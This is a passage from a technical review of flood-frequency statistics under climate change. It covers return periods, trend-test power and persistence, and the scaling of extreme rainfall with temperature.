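T_f is the reciprocal of the annual probability in a single future year. For the drifting river in year 50, it is 33 years. If the drift continued, the average wait from the end of that year would be about 21 years, because the probability would keep rising during the wait. T_f can show how much conditions have changed, but reading it as a waiting time overstates the wait.

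### The case for giving up return periods

Serinaldi (2015), in *Dismissing return periods!*, argued for abandoning the concept. People widely misunderstand return periods even in the stationary case, where the mathematics is settled, and he thought that extending them to drifting probabilities, or to several variables at once, added new misconceptions. With two variables, such as a flood's peak and volume, a "100-year event" may mean that either exceeds its limit or that both do. He recommended reporting the probability of exceedance and the risk of failure over a design life instead.

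In the stationary case, the average wait for a 100-year flood is 100 years, the median is 69, and the chance of seeing one within 100 years is 63 per cent. An expert can work all of this out from the number 100, because a constant annual probability p determines the whole distribution of waiting times. When p drifts, even an expert can't recover the distribution from the mean wait alone. The drifting river has a mean wait of 44 years and a median of 42, whereas a stationary river with the same mean would have a median of about 30.

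Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, came to a similar conclusion by studying the whole distribution of the time to the first exceedance. With constant p, the most likely year for the first exceedance is always next year, since any later date requires the river to have stayed below the level until then. With rising p, the most likely year can be later, and for the drifting river it is about 38 years away. Even for stationary rivers, Read and Vogel recommend replacing the average return period with reliability, the chance of getting through the planning period without an exceedance. Reliability is one minus the risk R, so the drifting river's 50-year reliability is 40 per cent.

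A companion paper, *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards* (Read and Vogel, 2016), treats pₜ as a hazard function, the rate of failure at time t among cases that have survived so far. The main benefit is that hydrologists can then use the mature theory of failure rates that change with age, which medical statisticians and engineers have long applied to deaths and breakdowns. The chance of surviving to time t is exp(−∫h), where ∫h is the hazard accumulated up to t. This is an approximation when the data come in whole years, but a good one for rare floods. Replacing the product in R by exp(−Σpₜ) changes the drifting river's 50-year risk from 60.3 to 59.9 per cent.

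The argument against using return periods as a design measure seems sound. An annual probability for a stated year and a risk over a stated period are both well defined, but when probabilities drift, a return period has at least three meanings, which give values from 33 to 53 years for one river. Risk over a design life doesn't suit every use, because a flood map has no design life and people protected by the same wall may plan over different periods. The annual probability is the natural choice in these cases, although Rootzén and Katz note that redrawing a floodplain every year would be impractical.

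### Floods that come in clusters

The formulas above count years, and a year with three floods counts once. Walter Langbein published the standard conversion between years and events in 1949. If T is the average number of years until a year with an exceedance, and ARI is the average interval between individual exceedances, then

1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI)

The formula assumes that exceedances arrive as a Poisson process, independently and at a constant rate. In the stationary version of the river, floods above 150 m³/s have an ARI of 4.7 years and a T of 5.2 years. For rare floods the difference approaches half a year, which is negligible.

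Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, examined whether the formula holds when these assumptions fail. For drifting rates, they replaced T and ARI with the expected waits from a stated starting year. The formula then holds closely for gradual drift and rare floods, but their conclusion that it holds for any form of drift is too strong. Suppose floods are impossible in the first year and a flood is certain at the very start of the second. The expected wait in continuous time is one year, so the formula gives T = 1.58, but the first flood year is year 2, so T is actually 2. For 275 m³/s on the drifting river, the waits are about 43.7 years for ARI and 44.2 years for T, as the formula predicts. Like every expected wait, both still depend on a forecast that extends indefinitely.

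The formula also survives when floods have several independent causes, such as snowmelt and summer storms, provided that each cause produces a Poisson process. The rates simply add, so two causes that each produce a given flood once in 100 years produce it together about once in 50. Clustering within years does change the formula. If the number of floods in a year has mean λ and variance λ + ψλ², a positive ψ means that floods bunch into certain years, as they do in many dry regions. Dell'Aira and colleagues derive

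T = 1 / {1 − (1 + ψ/ARI)^(−1/ψ)}

With ψ = 0.8 and one flood a year on average, T is 1.9 years instead of 1.6. For a flood with an ARI of 100 years, the difference is less than half a year. This kind of clustering therefore matters for stream ecology and nuisance flooding but hardly at all for dams. The derivation assumes a constant average rate, so it doesn't cover clustering and drift together.

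Clustering across years is more serious for design, because the product in R assumes that the years are independent. The long-term persistence that Hurst found on the Nile violates this assumption. Suppose a river is equally likely to spend the next 50 years in a wet state, where p is 1.9 per cent, or a dry one, where p is 0.1 per cent. The average annual probability is 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one exceedance is 33 per cent rather than 39, because the exceedances concentrate in the wet state. An engineer who has seen only the average would not be prepared for the wet state, in which the risk is 62 per cent.

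Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, estimate design life levels from records whose neighbouring values depend on each other. They take the maximum of every window of a given length, including overlapping windows, and measure how the median maximum grows as the windows lengthen. For heavy-tailed data, the median grows roughly as the window length to the power ξ, the shape parameter, so the slope of a log-log plot gives ξ. A design life ten times as long raises the median maximum by about 26 per cent if ξ = 0.1, and more than triples it if ξ = 0.5. They separately estimate how many extreme values tend to occur together.

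Cheng and colleagues applied the method to streamflow in Texas and Florida and to building claims under the National Flood Insurance Program in the same states. Insured losses grew much faster with the length of the period than streamflow did, so a design life level for streamflow cannot be used as one for insured losses. But Cheng and colleagues assume that each series is approximately stationary over the period they study. For a river whose flood probabilities drift and whose floods cluster over decades, one would have to simulate many possible 50-year histories from a model with both features and count how many contain an exceedance, because multiplying the annual probabilities is not enough.

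## Simulation studies of how much change a short record can reveal

The design-risk calculation for the drifting river assumed the engineer knows that its location parameter rises by 1 m³/s a year. In practice, the engineer has to work out from a few decades of annual peaks whether it rises at all. Hydrologists usually use a significance test for this. Simulations and power calculations show that these tests miss most trends of this size in records of ordinary length, and that they also find trends that don't exist in persistent records.

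### How the Mann–Kendall and Pettitt tests work

The Mann–Kendall test compares every year with every later year. It scores +1 if the later peak is higher and −1 if it is lower, and adds up the scores:

S = Σ sgn(zⱼ − zᵢ), summed over all pairs of years with i before j

For peaks of 120, 95, 140 and 150, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so S = 5 − 1 = 4. If the peaks in n years are independent and come from the same distribution, S averages zero and has variance n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18, provided no two peaks are equal. As Totaro, Gioia and Iacobellis (2020) explain in *Numerical investigation on the power of parametric and nonparametric tests*, the analyst moves S one unit towards zero, divides it by its standard deviation and compares the result with a normal distribution. In a 30-year record, which has 435 pairs, an upward trend is significant at the 5 per cent level if the later peak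 is higher in at least 273 pairs, or about 63 per cent.

Only the size ranking of the peaks matters, so a flood twice the size of any other counts no more than one that barely breaks the record. This limits the effect of a single freak year on the test. But S does not measure how fast floods are growing, so analysts often also report Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of years.

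Pettitt's test looks for a sudden shift at an unknown date. It splits the record after each year, compares every earlier peak with every later one, and subtracts the number of decreases from the number of increases. K is the largest difference from any split, ignoring its sign, and the p-value is roughly 2 exp(−6K²/(n³ + n²)). If the best split of a 30-year record falls in the middle, there are 225 comparisons, and at least 178 must be in the same direction for the shift to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is this high because the test picks the best of 29 possible splits.

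Slater and colleagues describe a comparison of change-point tests on simulated and real records with known breaks. Pettitt's test gave the best balance between finding breaks and avoiding false ones. A test for sudden changes in spread located only about a quarter of the known breaks, which is a serious weakness for flood design because a wider spread affects the rarest floods most.

### What a missed trend means for a flood wall

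A false positive, or type I error, is a reported trend where none exists. A false negative, or type II error, is a missed trend, which was the error that worried Milly and colleagues. Power is the chance that a test detects a real trend. In *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013) applied these terms to flood defences. A false positive leads a town to pay for a wall it doesn't need, while a false negative leaves it to flood behind a wall that is too low. They complained that thousands of trend studies set the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent but include little or nothing about the chance of a miss. They also argued that a miss often costs much more, though they gave no figures.

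One can work out the power for the drifting river by hand. Its annual peaks have a standard deviation of about 45 m³/s around the trend. If the years are independent, a straight line fitted to n years estimates the slope with standard error

s = 45 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

Treating the estimate as normally distributed and the 45 as known, the chance that a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects a rise of b a year is

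power ≈ Φ(b/s − 1.96) + Φ(−b/s − 1.96)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For b = 1 this gives:

| Years of record | Standard error of slope | Smallest significant slope | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.74 | 3.42 | 9% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 1.86 | 18% |
| 40 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 62% |
| 60 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 85% |

The test's power reaches 80 per cent, a common target, after 58 years. By then the annual chance of exceeding 275 m³/s has risen from 1 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. With 30 years of data, the test detects the rise only if the estimate is at least 1.86, which is 86 per cent above the true value.

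The normal approximation is rough because flood peaks are skewed. In simulations by Önöz and colleagues, the straight-line test had less power than Mann–Kendall on skewed data, but nearly equal power when the skew was moderate. *Parametric Assessment of Trend Test Power in a Changing Environment* (Gioia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) simulated annual maxima of rainfall, river flow and wind speed, and found that power depended strongly on the size of the trend and the relative spread of the distribution, as it does in the formula above.

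The best limit on false positives depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an engineer with 30 years of data thinks that a rise of 1 a year and no rise are equally likely, and uses a one-sided test, as Vogel and colleagues do. With a 5 per cent limit on false positives, the test has a power of 28 per cent. That limit minimises the expected loss only if preparing for an imaginary trend costs about 3.3 times as much as ignoring a real one. If the two mistakes cost the same, the best rule accepts a 30 per cent chance of each. Vogel and colleagues consider ignoring a real trend the more costly mistake, which would justify accepting still more false positives.

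### British rivers and the 20 per cent allowance

Prosdocimi, Kjeldsen and Svensson (2014), in *Non-stationarity in annual and seasonal series of peak flow and precipitation*, looked for trends at 446 UK stations, with an average of 39 years of data between 1961 and 2010. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the annual peak. Among the 398 stations where the scatter around the line looked normal, 18 per cent had a significant upward trend and 3 per cent a significant downward one. Chance would produce about 5 per cent of each.

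That is more rises than chance would produce at independent stations, but neighbouring rivers flood in the same storms, so the 398 stations provide far fewer than 398 independent pieces of evidence. Human alteration of the rivers doesn't seem to be the cause, since nearly undisturbed catchments showed almost the same percentages. Prosdocimi and colleagues connect the rises in the north and west mainly with the position of the Atlantic storm track, which increasingly favoured storms there from the 1960s to the 1990s, but a test cannot show whether such a shift will last.

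British guidance already told engineers to add 20 per cent to design flows to allow for change by 2085. Prosdocimi and colleagues therefore tested whether floods are growing faster than this allowance assumes, which is more useful than the usual test for any trend. In one test they presumed that the rise would stay below 20 per cent unless the data showed otherwise. In the other they presumed that it would exceed 20 per cent, which puts the burden of proof where Vogel and colleagues wanted it. At about 80 per cent of stations they could reject neither presumption. Reversing the burden of proof changes what an engineer does by default, but it does not add information to a short record.

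Prosdocimi and colleagues made two estimates of how long engineers would have to wait for reasonable power to detect a trend in floods. If the trend continues to explain the same small share of the variation in floods as it does now, it might take another 500 years. If instead the slope and the scatter around the trend stay the same, engineers should have reasonable power by the end of this century.

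The 500-year figure oddly assumes that a trend explains the same share of the variance however long the record is. A steady trend explains more as the record lengthens. On the drifting river, it explains 3.6 per cent of the variance over 30 years and 9.3 per cent over 50. Holding the share at 3.6 per cent would imply that 80 per cent power takes about 210 years of data, when the correct figure is 58. The end-of-century estimate is therefore the better one, and Prosdocimi and colleagues also prefer its method. That estimate is still a long wait. If the drifting river rose by only 20 per cent in 85 years, or about 0.28 m³/s a year, 80 per cent power would take about 130 years of data.

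### Persistence and false alarms

All these calculations assume that years are independent. Cohn and Lins simulated what happens when wet and dry decades cluster. They generated series with no trend, using seven record lengths from 100 to 2,000 values and five strengths of persistence, from none to a Hurst coefficient of 0.9. At a coefficient of about 0.85, the ordinary straight-line test reported a significant trend about half the time, and longer records did not fix this. A test that allowed only for correlation between one year and the next still gave five times the intended number of false positives at the strongest persistence.

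Cohn and Lins designed a test that allows for long-term persistence and keeps the false positive rate near 5 per cent. Their published power curves, which are for series without persistence, show that it is almost as powerful as the ordinary test, so they called the penalty for using it small. Where persistence is real, natural swings make the trend harder to detect, and any valid test loses power. If the drifting river had a Hurst coefficient of 0.7, the ordinary test would find a trend in roughly 22 per cent of 50-year records that had none. An engineer who knew the coefficient and corrected for it would detect the real rise about 30 per cent of the time, instead of 62.

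Flood peaks may be less persistent than temperature or annual flow. Prosdocimi and colleagues found that correlation between years in their UK series was mostly not significant. However, persistence is as hard to detect in a short record as a trend is, and Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018) built an example to demonstrate this in *Untenable nonstationarity*.

One study presented a century of annual flows for two rivers, the Nera and the Velino. Five versions of Pettitt's test, four of which allowed for some form of correlation between years, all found a break around 1974–75 in both records. Splitting each record at the break removed the correlation between years, and neither half contained a further trend or break. An analyst would normally conclude that something had happened to both rivers in the mid-1970s and look for a physical cause, such as a dam.

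Both records were artificial. The "Nera" was independent noise with a step added. The "Velino" was a stretch of a stationary series of 2,000 values with a Hurst coefficient of 0.8, which the standard estimate put at only 0.66. Such stretches are easy to find by eye in a persistent series, so the example shows that careful testing can go wrong, but it does not measure how often. Something similar has happened with real data. Several studies reported that Mediterranean rainfall had declined since the 1960s, and some blamed human influence on the climate, but Slater and colleagues note that the decline is within the range seen in records going back to the mid-nineteenth century.

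Serinaldi and colleagues conclude that a trend test can never establish non-stationarity. The null model usually assumes that years are independent as well as that there is no trend, and a small p-value doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Like Koutsoyiannis, they accept a non-stationary model only if something outside the record gives a reason to expect a particular change. If engineers already know that a new dam affects a river, testing for a change is pointless, and they should estimate the size of the change instead. Serinaldi and colleagues would keep trend tests only for preliminary screening.

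The reasoning is sound, and it also applies to a negative result. The engineer began by giving equal odds to no rise and a rise of 1 m³/s a year. If the two-sided test on 30 independent years finds no significant trend, the probability of the rise should drop only from 50 to 46 per cent, because the test would miss such a rise 82 per cent of the time. After 50 years without a significant result, the probability would be 29 per cent. "No significant trend" in a 30-year record is therefore almost no evidence that the trend is absent. Even when the best estimate from a 30-year record is exactly zero, the confidence interval still includes a rise of 1.86 m³/s a year, which would add 93 m³/s in 50 years.

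A significant trend is slightly stronger evidence than Serinaldi and colleagues suggest. If the years are independent, it would raise the engineer's probability from 50 to 79 per cent. This assumes a false positive rate of 5 per cent, but unrecognised persistence can make that rate several times higher.

### Pooling, counts and covariates

Neighbouring gauges can partly make up for missing years, but their floods are correlated, which limits the gain. Averaging ten rivers like the drifting one, all with the same trend, would raise the power of a 30-year test from 18 to about 91 per cent if their floods were independent. If the correlation between any two rivers is 0.3, ten gauges give a power of 41 per cent, and adding more cannot raise it above about 49 per cent.

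Pooling also requires a region in which rivers change together. Prosdocimi and colleagues thought the UK might divide into a north-west and a south-east, but doubted that these were as well defined as the regions used in French and Alpine studies. Some pooled tests need data from every station for the same years, and many UK records have gaps. Slater and colleagues add that if the climate stayed in one phase of a slow natural cycle throughout the records, even a thousand gauges would have sampled only that phase, a limit that no statistical method can remove.

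Testing many series separately makes false positives more likely. Fifteen independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level have a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one. *From Daily Fluctuations to Annual Hydrological Cycles* (2026), a study of the Senegal River's inflows to hydropower, ran 15 Kendall trend tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It treated a result as robust only if it survived correction or if related measures consistently supported it. On the drifting river, the same correction would cut the power of a 50-year test from 62 to 25 per cent.

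Analysts can also count floods above a threshold. Slater and colleagues report that counts generally reveal change better than magnitudes do, since they use more events and are less affected by measurement error. The gain depends on the threshold. On the drifting river, floods above 80 m³/s initially occur about twice a year. A 30-year record would contain about 110 of them, and a test for a rising count would detect the increase about 90 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 150 m³/s, the record would contain only about ten floods, and the test would detect the increase 13 per cent of the time, less often than a test using the annual maxima.

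These figures assume that floods arrive independently and that small floods change in step with large ones. A low threshold requires the second assumption because the test detects a change in ordinary high water, from which the engineer has to infer a change in the floods that would overtop the wall. Independence is also doubtful, because wet and dry spells can last for years. Analysts usually group high flows that occur close together into one flood, but this accounts for dependence only over days or weeks (US guidance in 1976 required a gap of at least five days plus the natural logarithm of the basin's area in square miles).

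Finally, a physically justified covariate can explain some of the scatter. Prosdocimi and colleagues added a measure of each year's heavy rainfall, the 99th percentile of daily totals, which on its own explained about 20 per cent of the variation in peaks at the median station. Removing that much scatter from the drifting river would raise the power of a 30-year test only from 18 to 22 per cent. Knowing in advance that the trend should be upward helps more, because it justifies a one-sided test with a power of 28 per cent, but the engineer has to choose the direction before looking at the data.

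Including rainfall also changed what the trend measured, to the change in floods for a given amount of heavy rain. The share of UK stations with significant rises fell from 18 to 10 per cent, and the share with significant falls grew from 3 to 8 per cent. If warming increases floods by making heavy rain heavier, the adjusted trend leaves out that increase, which the wall still has to withstand, so the engineer must forecast the rainfall separately.

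## Physical theory and rain-gauge studies of temperature as a covariate

A covariate that explains past floods helps an engineer only if someone can forecast it and its link with floods is likely to last. The calendar year is easy to forecast but doesn't cause floods, so a model that uses it would keep raising the estimated flood level at the old rate even if global warming slowed. Wasko, Westra and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of climate change science*, therefore see little basis for confident projections from such models. A physical covariate affects floods through a known mechanism. Temperature is the usual choice for heavy rain, because warmer air can hold more water vapour and thermodynamics predicts how much more.

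### From vapour pressure to heavy rain

Saturation vapour pressure, e, is the pressure of the water vapour in air that can hold no more of it. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation gives its proportional increase per degree:

(1/e) × de/dT = L/(RT²)

Here T is the absolute temperature, L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, and R is the gas constant for water vapour. Da Silva and Haerter (2025), in *Super-Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of extreme precipitation*, use a standard approximation to the solution, in pascals, with t in degrees Celsius:

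e(t) = 610.94 × exp{17.625t/(243.04 + t)}

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the increase per degree:

17.625 × 243.04/(243.04 + t)²

This is 7.3 per cent at 0 °C, 6.4 per cent at 15 °C and 6.0 per cent at 25 °C. Hydrologists call it the Clausius–Clapeyron rate and usually round it to 6 or 7 per cent.

The rate applies to vapour, and extending it to rain takes further assumptions. A storm's rain rate is roughly the amount of vapour in the air that feeds it, times the speed at which that air rises, times the share of the vapour that falls as rain. If these factors change by small percentages, the rain rate changes by about the sum of those percentages. Rain therefore gets 7 per cent heavier per degree if vapour increases by 7 per cent and the other two factors stay the same.

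Vapour increases at the full Clausius–Clapeyron rate only if relative humidity stays constant. Climate models predict that it stays nearly constant, but less so over land, where the supply of moisture can be limited. *Scaling and trends of hourly precipitation extremes in two different climate zones* (Lenderink, Mok and colleagues, 2011) cites a comparison of models in which moisture over the continents rose 1 to 2 percentage points per degree more slowly than that rate.

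Updraughts may change too. Condensing vapour releases heat, which can make the air rise faster and extreme rain increase faster than the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. But warmer saturated air cools more slowly as it rises, so less of its vapour condenses for each metre it climbs. *The physical basis for increases in precipitation extremes* (O'Gorman and Schneider, 2009) found that in climate models, extreme rain outside the tropics consistently increased more slowly than vapour. In the tropics, the results varied between models.

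Finally, the amount of rain at a gauge depends on how large the storm is, how long it stays and whether it comes at all. Warming can move storm tracks, which could raise or lower local extremes regardless of how water vapour changes. The Clausius–Clapeyron rate is therefore a benchmark from which observations may differ.

### Annual maxima and global temperature

Westra, Alexander and Zwiers (2013), in *Global Increasing Trends in Annual Maximum Daily Precipitation*, compared the benchmark with records from 8,326 gauges, each with more than 30 years of data between 1900 and 2009. At each gauge they fitted a GEV distribution to the rainfall on each year's wettest day, with location parameter a + b × global temperature. At the median gauge, the annual maximum rose by 7.7 per cent per degree of global warming. Requiring longer records, or using only the years before or after 1960, gave medians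 between 5.9 and 7.2 per cent. Correcting for the uneven spread of gauges gave 7.0 per cent.

Only 10.0 per cent of individual gauges had a significant positive link with temperature, and 2.2 per cent had a significant negative one, when chance would produce about 2.5 per cent of each. To test whether chance could explain the excess of positive links, Westra and colleagues shuffled the years 1,000 times, keeping each year's values from all gauges together so that neighbouring gauges stayed correlated. None of the shuffled datasets came close to 10 per cent positive links.

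The low share of significant gauges is expected from the power calculations in the previous section. The world warmed by well under a degree during a typical 53-year record, so the predicted rise in the annual maximum is about 5 per cent. By comparison, if a gauge's maxima varied as much relative to their mean as the example river's peaks, their year-to-year variation would be about 37 per cent of the mean.

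The match with a rate that physicists had predicted is much stronger evidence than a positive link alone, because many other things rose along with temperature. But the matching rate is an average over very different places. The estimated rates were highest near the equator, where one latitude band had only 59 gauges, and indistinguishable from zero around 13°S and 11°N. Westra and colleagues suggest that changes in atmospheric circulation may explain some of this variation.

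The design also leaves the rarest events uncertain, because only the location parameter depends on temperature. For a gauge with location 50 mm, scale 15 mm and shape 0.1, the 100-year daily rainfall is 138 mm. If one degree of warming raises the location by 7 per cent and leaves the scale unchanged, the 100-year level rises by 2.5 per cent, to 141 mm. If the scale also rises by 7 per cent, the 100-year level rises by 7 per cent, to 147 mm. Westra and colleagues tried letting the scale vary and got very similar results, so they kept the simpler model. Wasko and colleagues cite newer evidence that both parameters should change.

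Yin, Gao and Porporato (2026), in *Scaling of Rainfall Intensity and Frequency with Rising Temperatures*, give some support for changing both. They analysed nearly 50,000 gauges in 15-year blocks and found that the 80th and 90th percentiles of wet-day rain stayed roughly proportional to the wet-day average, as they would if the whole distribution stretched. However, the 90th percentile of wet days is far less extreme than a 100-year storm. The most common change in wet-day rain followed the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, but most gauges were below it.

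Yin and colleagues also explain how extreme rain can increase much faster than total rain. Average rainfall is the frequency of wet days times the average amount on a wet day, and worldwide it should rise by only 1 to 3 per cent per degree of warming. If the amount on wet days rises by 7 per cent, wet days must become about 4 to 6 per cent rarer. When rain falls in heavier bursts, more of it runs off and less evaporates, so the air takes longer to regain its moisture.

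### Hourly rain and the temperature of the day

Short bursts of rain seemed to intensify faster with warming than the Clausius–Clapeyron relation predicts. In 2008 Geert Lenderink and Erik van Meijgaard reported that the heaviest hourly rain in the Netherlands increased by about 14 per cent per degree on warm days, twice the predicted rate. They compared days of different temperatures, whereas Westra and colleagues compared years.

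Lenderink and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2011 with Dutch data and a record from Hong Kong that began in 1885. Instead of temperature they used the dew point, the temperature to which air must cool to become saturated, which measures the vapour in the air. They took the dew point from four hours before the rain, because a shower changes the humidity around it. Between about 12 and 20 °C, the heaviest hourly rain increased by about 14 per cent per degree in both places. It stopped increasing above 23 °C, so the Hong Kong record shows no increase between 23 and 26 °C, where the 14 per cent rate would predict rain 48 per cent heavier.

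One explanation for the doubled rate is that the extra heat from condensation strengthens thunderstorms. The other is that the mix of rain types changes with temperature. Cool days bring mostly steady, light rain from wide layers of cloud (stratiform rain), and warm days bring more thunderstorms (convective rain).

A made-up example shows how strong the mixing effect can be. Suppose that at 10 °C steady rain averages 1 mm an hour and thunderstorm rain 8 mm an hour, that the intensities of both types are exponentially distributed, and that both averages increase by 7 per cent per degree. If thunderstorms produce 5 per cent of the rainy intervals at 10 °C and 10 per cent at 15 °C, the 99th percentile of all rain doubles from 12.9 to 25.8 mm an hour. This is an increase of about 15 per cent per degree, roughly twice the rate for either type alone.

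Da Silva and Haerter used lightning to separate convective from stratiform rain. They analyzed data from 514 German stations that recorded rain and dew point every ten minutes from 2005 to 2020. They counted rain as convective if lightning struck the ground within 5 km during the same ten minutes, and as stratiform if there was no lightning within 300 km over three hours. Extremes of each type rose at about the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, and convective extremes were about eight times as heavy as stratiform ones. Extremes of all rain together rose at nearly twice that rate.

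The lightning data also explain why earlier researchers had found the doubled rate even in convective rain. When Da Silva and Haerter widened the radius from 5 km to 300 km, the convective class included steady rain, and the slope rose from 0.9 to 1.5 times the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. About half of all rain fitted neither definition, but its extremes also rose at close to the Clausius–Clapeyron rate.

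This is good evidence for the mixing explanation in Germany, but it is less clear whether it settles the question in places with a very different climate, such as Hong Kong. The higher rate also still matters for flooding. Large storm clusters contain both types of rain, and their thunderstorm share grows with the dew point, so their heaviest rain increases faster than vapour. The University of Potsdam (2025), where both researchers work, noted that such clusters cause most of the extreme rain that leads to flash floods.

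### Why day-to-day rates can mislead about warming

A warm day in today's climate can differ from an ordinary day in a warmer climate in ways that affect rain. Hot summer days often come with high pressure and dry air, which suppress rain, so day-to-day comparisons can show rain decreasing with temperature even where warming would increase it. Rain also cools the air, so local temperature is partly an effect of the storm. Using dew point instead of temperature removes some of these problems, but the type of rain can still change with the season. If thunderstorms are more common on warm days because it is summer, a warmer climate need not bring the same increase in thunderstorms.

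Westra and colleagues chose global temperature partly because the moisture in a storm may have evaporated far away, and the temperature at the gauge that day is a poor guide to how much moisture was available.

With long records, researchers can check whether day-to-day rates predict changes over decades. At De Bilt in the Netherlands, Lenderink and colleagues found that hourly rainfall extremes since 1906 had varied with the dew point by 10 to 14 per cent per degree, close to the day-to-day rate. In Hong Kong, extremes also rose over the century, but humidity explained the rise only outside the wet season.

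Germany gave a different answer. Haerter, Hollstein and Da Silva (2026), in *Do short-duration precipitation extremes follow observed temperature trends*, found that the country had warmed markedly over 30 years while short-duration extremes rose modestly or not detectably. The temperature in the dry intervals before rain had risen far less than the average temperature. The relevant rate is a product of two terms:

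change in rain per degree of average warming = change in rain per degree before rain × warming before rain per degree of average warming

If rain increases by 7 per cent for each degree of temperature before a storm, but pre-storm temperatures rise only half as fast as the average, then rain increases by 3.5 per cent per degree of average warming. Thirty years is a short record for extremes, so the German result may partly be noise. But it shows that a physical rate measured accurately from individual storms can still be the wrong coefficient for a model based on average temperature.

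Even two long-run rates may not be directly comparable, because one may be per degree of global warming and the other per degree of local warming. Land warms faster than the globe as a whole. If a region warms by 1.5 degrees for each global degree, a rate of 7 per cent per global degree is about 4.7 per cent per local degree, and an engineer who multiplies the 7 per cent rate by the local warming will overestimate the change.

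Studies also define extreme rain differently, a weakness that Andria, Borga and Marani (2025) point out in *Thermodynamic Versus Large-Scale Controls on Extreme Precipitation*. For example, if one day in five is wet, the 90th percentile of wet days is the 98th percentile of all days. Yin and colleagues show that lower percentiles of all days have lower rates because they also reflect changes in how often it rains.

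### Combined rates for daily and hourly rain

Wasko and colleagues combined the evidence for Australia. They found 40 papers on temperature and rainfall intensity, divided roughly evenly among historical trends, day-to-day scaling and model projections, and supplemented them with international work. Several of the review's authors each made an estimate independently and then agreed on a consensus:

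| Duration of rain | Central estimate per degree of global warming | Likely range (about 66 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or less | 15% | 7–28% |
| 24 hours or more | 8% | 2–15% |

The higher rate for short bursts agrees with a 2021 review by Hayley Fowler and colleagues, which Wasko and colleagues cite as concluding that shorter storms are likely to intensify more than longer ones. The daily estimate is close to what Westra and colleagues found worldwide.

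The hourly estimate is much less certain. It depends mostly on historical trends, since Wasko and colleagues had only one regional model to compare them with. In one study they reviewed, the wettest hour of the year in Australia became 9.4 per cent heavier between 1966–1989 and 1990–2013. The world warmed by only about half a degree between those periods, so the increase works out at 19.5 per cent per degree. If natural variation contributed 3 of the 9.4 percentage points, the rate would drop to about 13 per cent per degree. After two degrees of warming, the likely range of 7 to 28 per cent per degree means an increase of 14 to 64 per cent.

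The same rates are meant to apply to everything from annual maxima to the largest rainfall physically possible. Some evidence suggests that rarer storms intensify more, but Wasko and colleagues judged it too limited to justify a separate rate. The table's rates for the rarest storms therefore rest more on informed judgement than on measurement.

### Why heavier rain has not meant larger floods everywhere

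River floods have not consistently increased with extreme rainfall. *If Precipitation Extremes Are Increasing, Why Aren't Floods?* (Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier, 2018) lists many studies that found little or no increase in flood size, and some that found more decreases than increases.

Soil moisture is part of the answer. Across the contiguous United States, only 36 per cent of extreme rainfall events led to an extreme river flow. The share was 62 per cent when the soil was wetter than usual beforehand and 13 per cent when it was drier. These percentages imply that about 47 per cent of the extreme rainfall events occurred on wetter soil. If that fell to 40 per cent, extreme rainfall events would have to become about 10 per cent more frequent to keep the number of extreme flows the same.

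Dry soil matters less in the largest storms. Suppose a storm brings 100 mm of rain and the soil absorbs 40 mm, leaving 60 mm to run off. Warming raises the rain to 107 mm but also dries the soil, which now absorbs 50 mm, so runoff falls to 57 mm. In a storm that brought 250 mm before warming, the same 7% increase in rain and 10 mm of extra absorption raise runoff from 210 to 217.5 mm. Sharma and colleagues generally expect the rarest floods to grow and ordinary ones to shrink.

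Australian rivers show a similar pattern. Wasko and colleagues report that more gauges have recorded falling annual peaks than rising ones, although rarer floods have become more frequent since the late nineteenth century. A GEV model in which only the location depends on temperature cannot reproduce this, because it moves common and rare floods in the same direction. If the example river's location fell from 100 to 95 m³/s while its scale rose from 30 to 33, the 2-year level would fall from 111 to 107 and the 100-year level would rise from 275 to 288.

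Catchment size also matters, because an intense storm can cover and saturate a small catchment but only part of a large one. There is some evidence that storms are covering smaller areas. In cities, where the ground absorbs little, floods should follow rainfall more closely. Columbia Engineering's *Rising Temperatures and Human Activity Are Increasing Storm Runoff and Flash Floods* (2018) describes a global analysis that found extreme flash floods growing. This is compatible with shrinking floods on large rivers, because flash floods mostly happen in small catchments that respond quickly.

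Where floods come from melting snow, warming can reduce them by leaving less snow to melt. Floods caused by rain falling on snow have become rarer at low elevations, where there is now less snow, and more common at higher elevations, where some of the snowfall has turned to rain. Temperature can therefore have a positive coefficient for one river and a negative one for another. The coefficient can also change for a single river if rain replaces snowmelt as the main cause of its floods.

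Adding soil moisture, rainfall and evaporation as covariates describes the mechanism better, but the engineer then has to forecast all of them. Wasko reports in *Climate Change updates to ARR* that the review behind Australia's updated guidance found no defensible way to put climate change directly into flood frequency analysis.

### What temperature offers as a covariate

The case for temperature is therefore much better for rain than for rivers. Global temperature has several properties that make it useful:

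- It has an interval scale. A rise from 14 to 15 °C is the same size as a rise from 15 to 16 °C, so a rate per degree has a fixed meaning. A ranking of years from coolest to warmest would not provide this.
- A known mechanism links it to extreme rain and predicts the approximate size of the effect, so researchers can check a fitted coefficient against theory.
- Its record is long and doesn't depend on rainfall data. Four main global series go back to the mid-1800s, and Westra and colleagues note that they agree very well.
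- Climate models project it for different levels of emissions, although the projections have errors of their own.
- A single storm hardly affects it. A shower cools the air around a gauge but not the planet, so there is little doubt about which is the cause.
- Every gauge shares it, so researchers can pool thousands of short records to estimate a typical rate.

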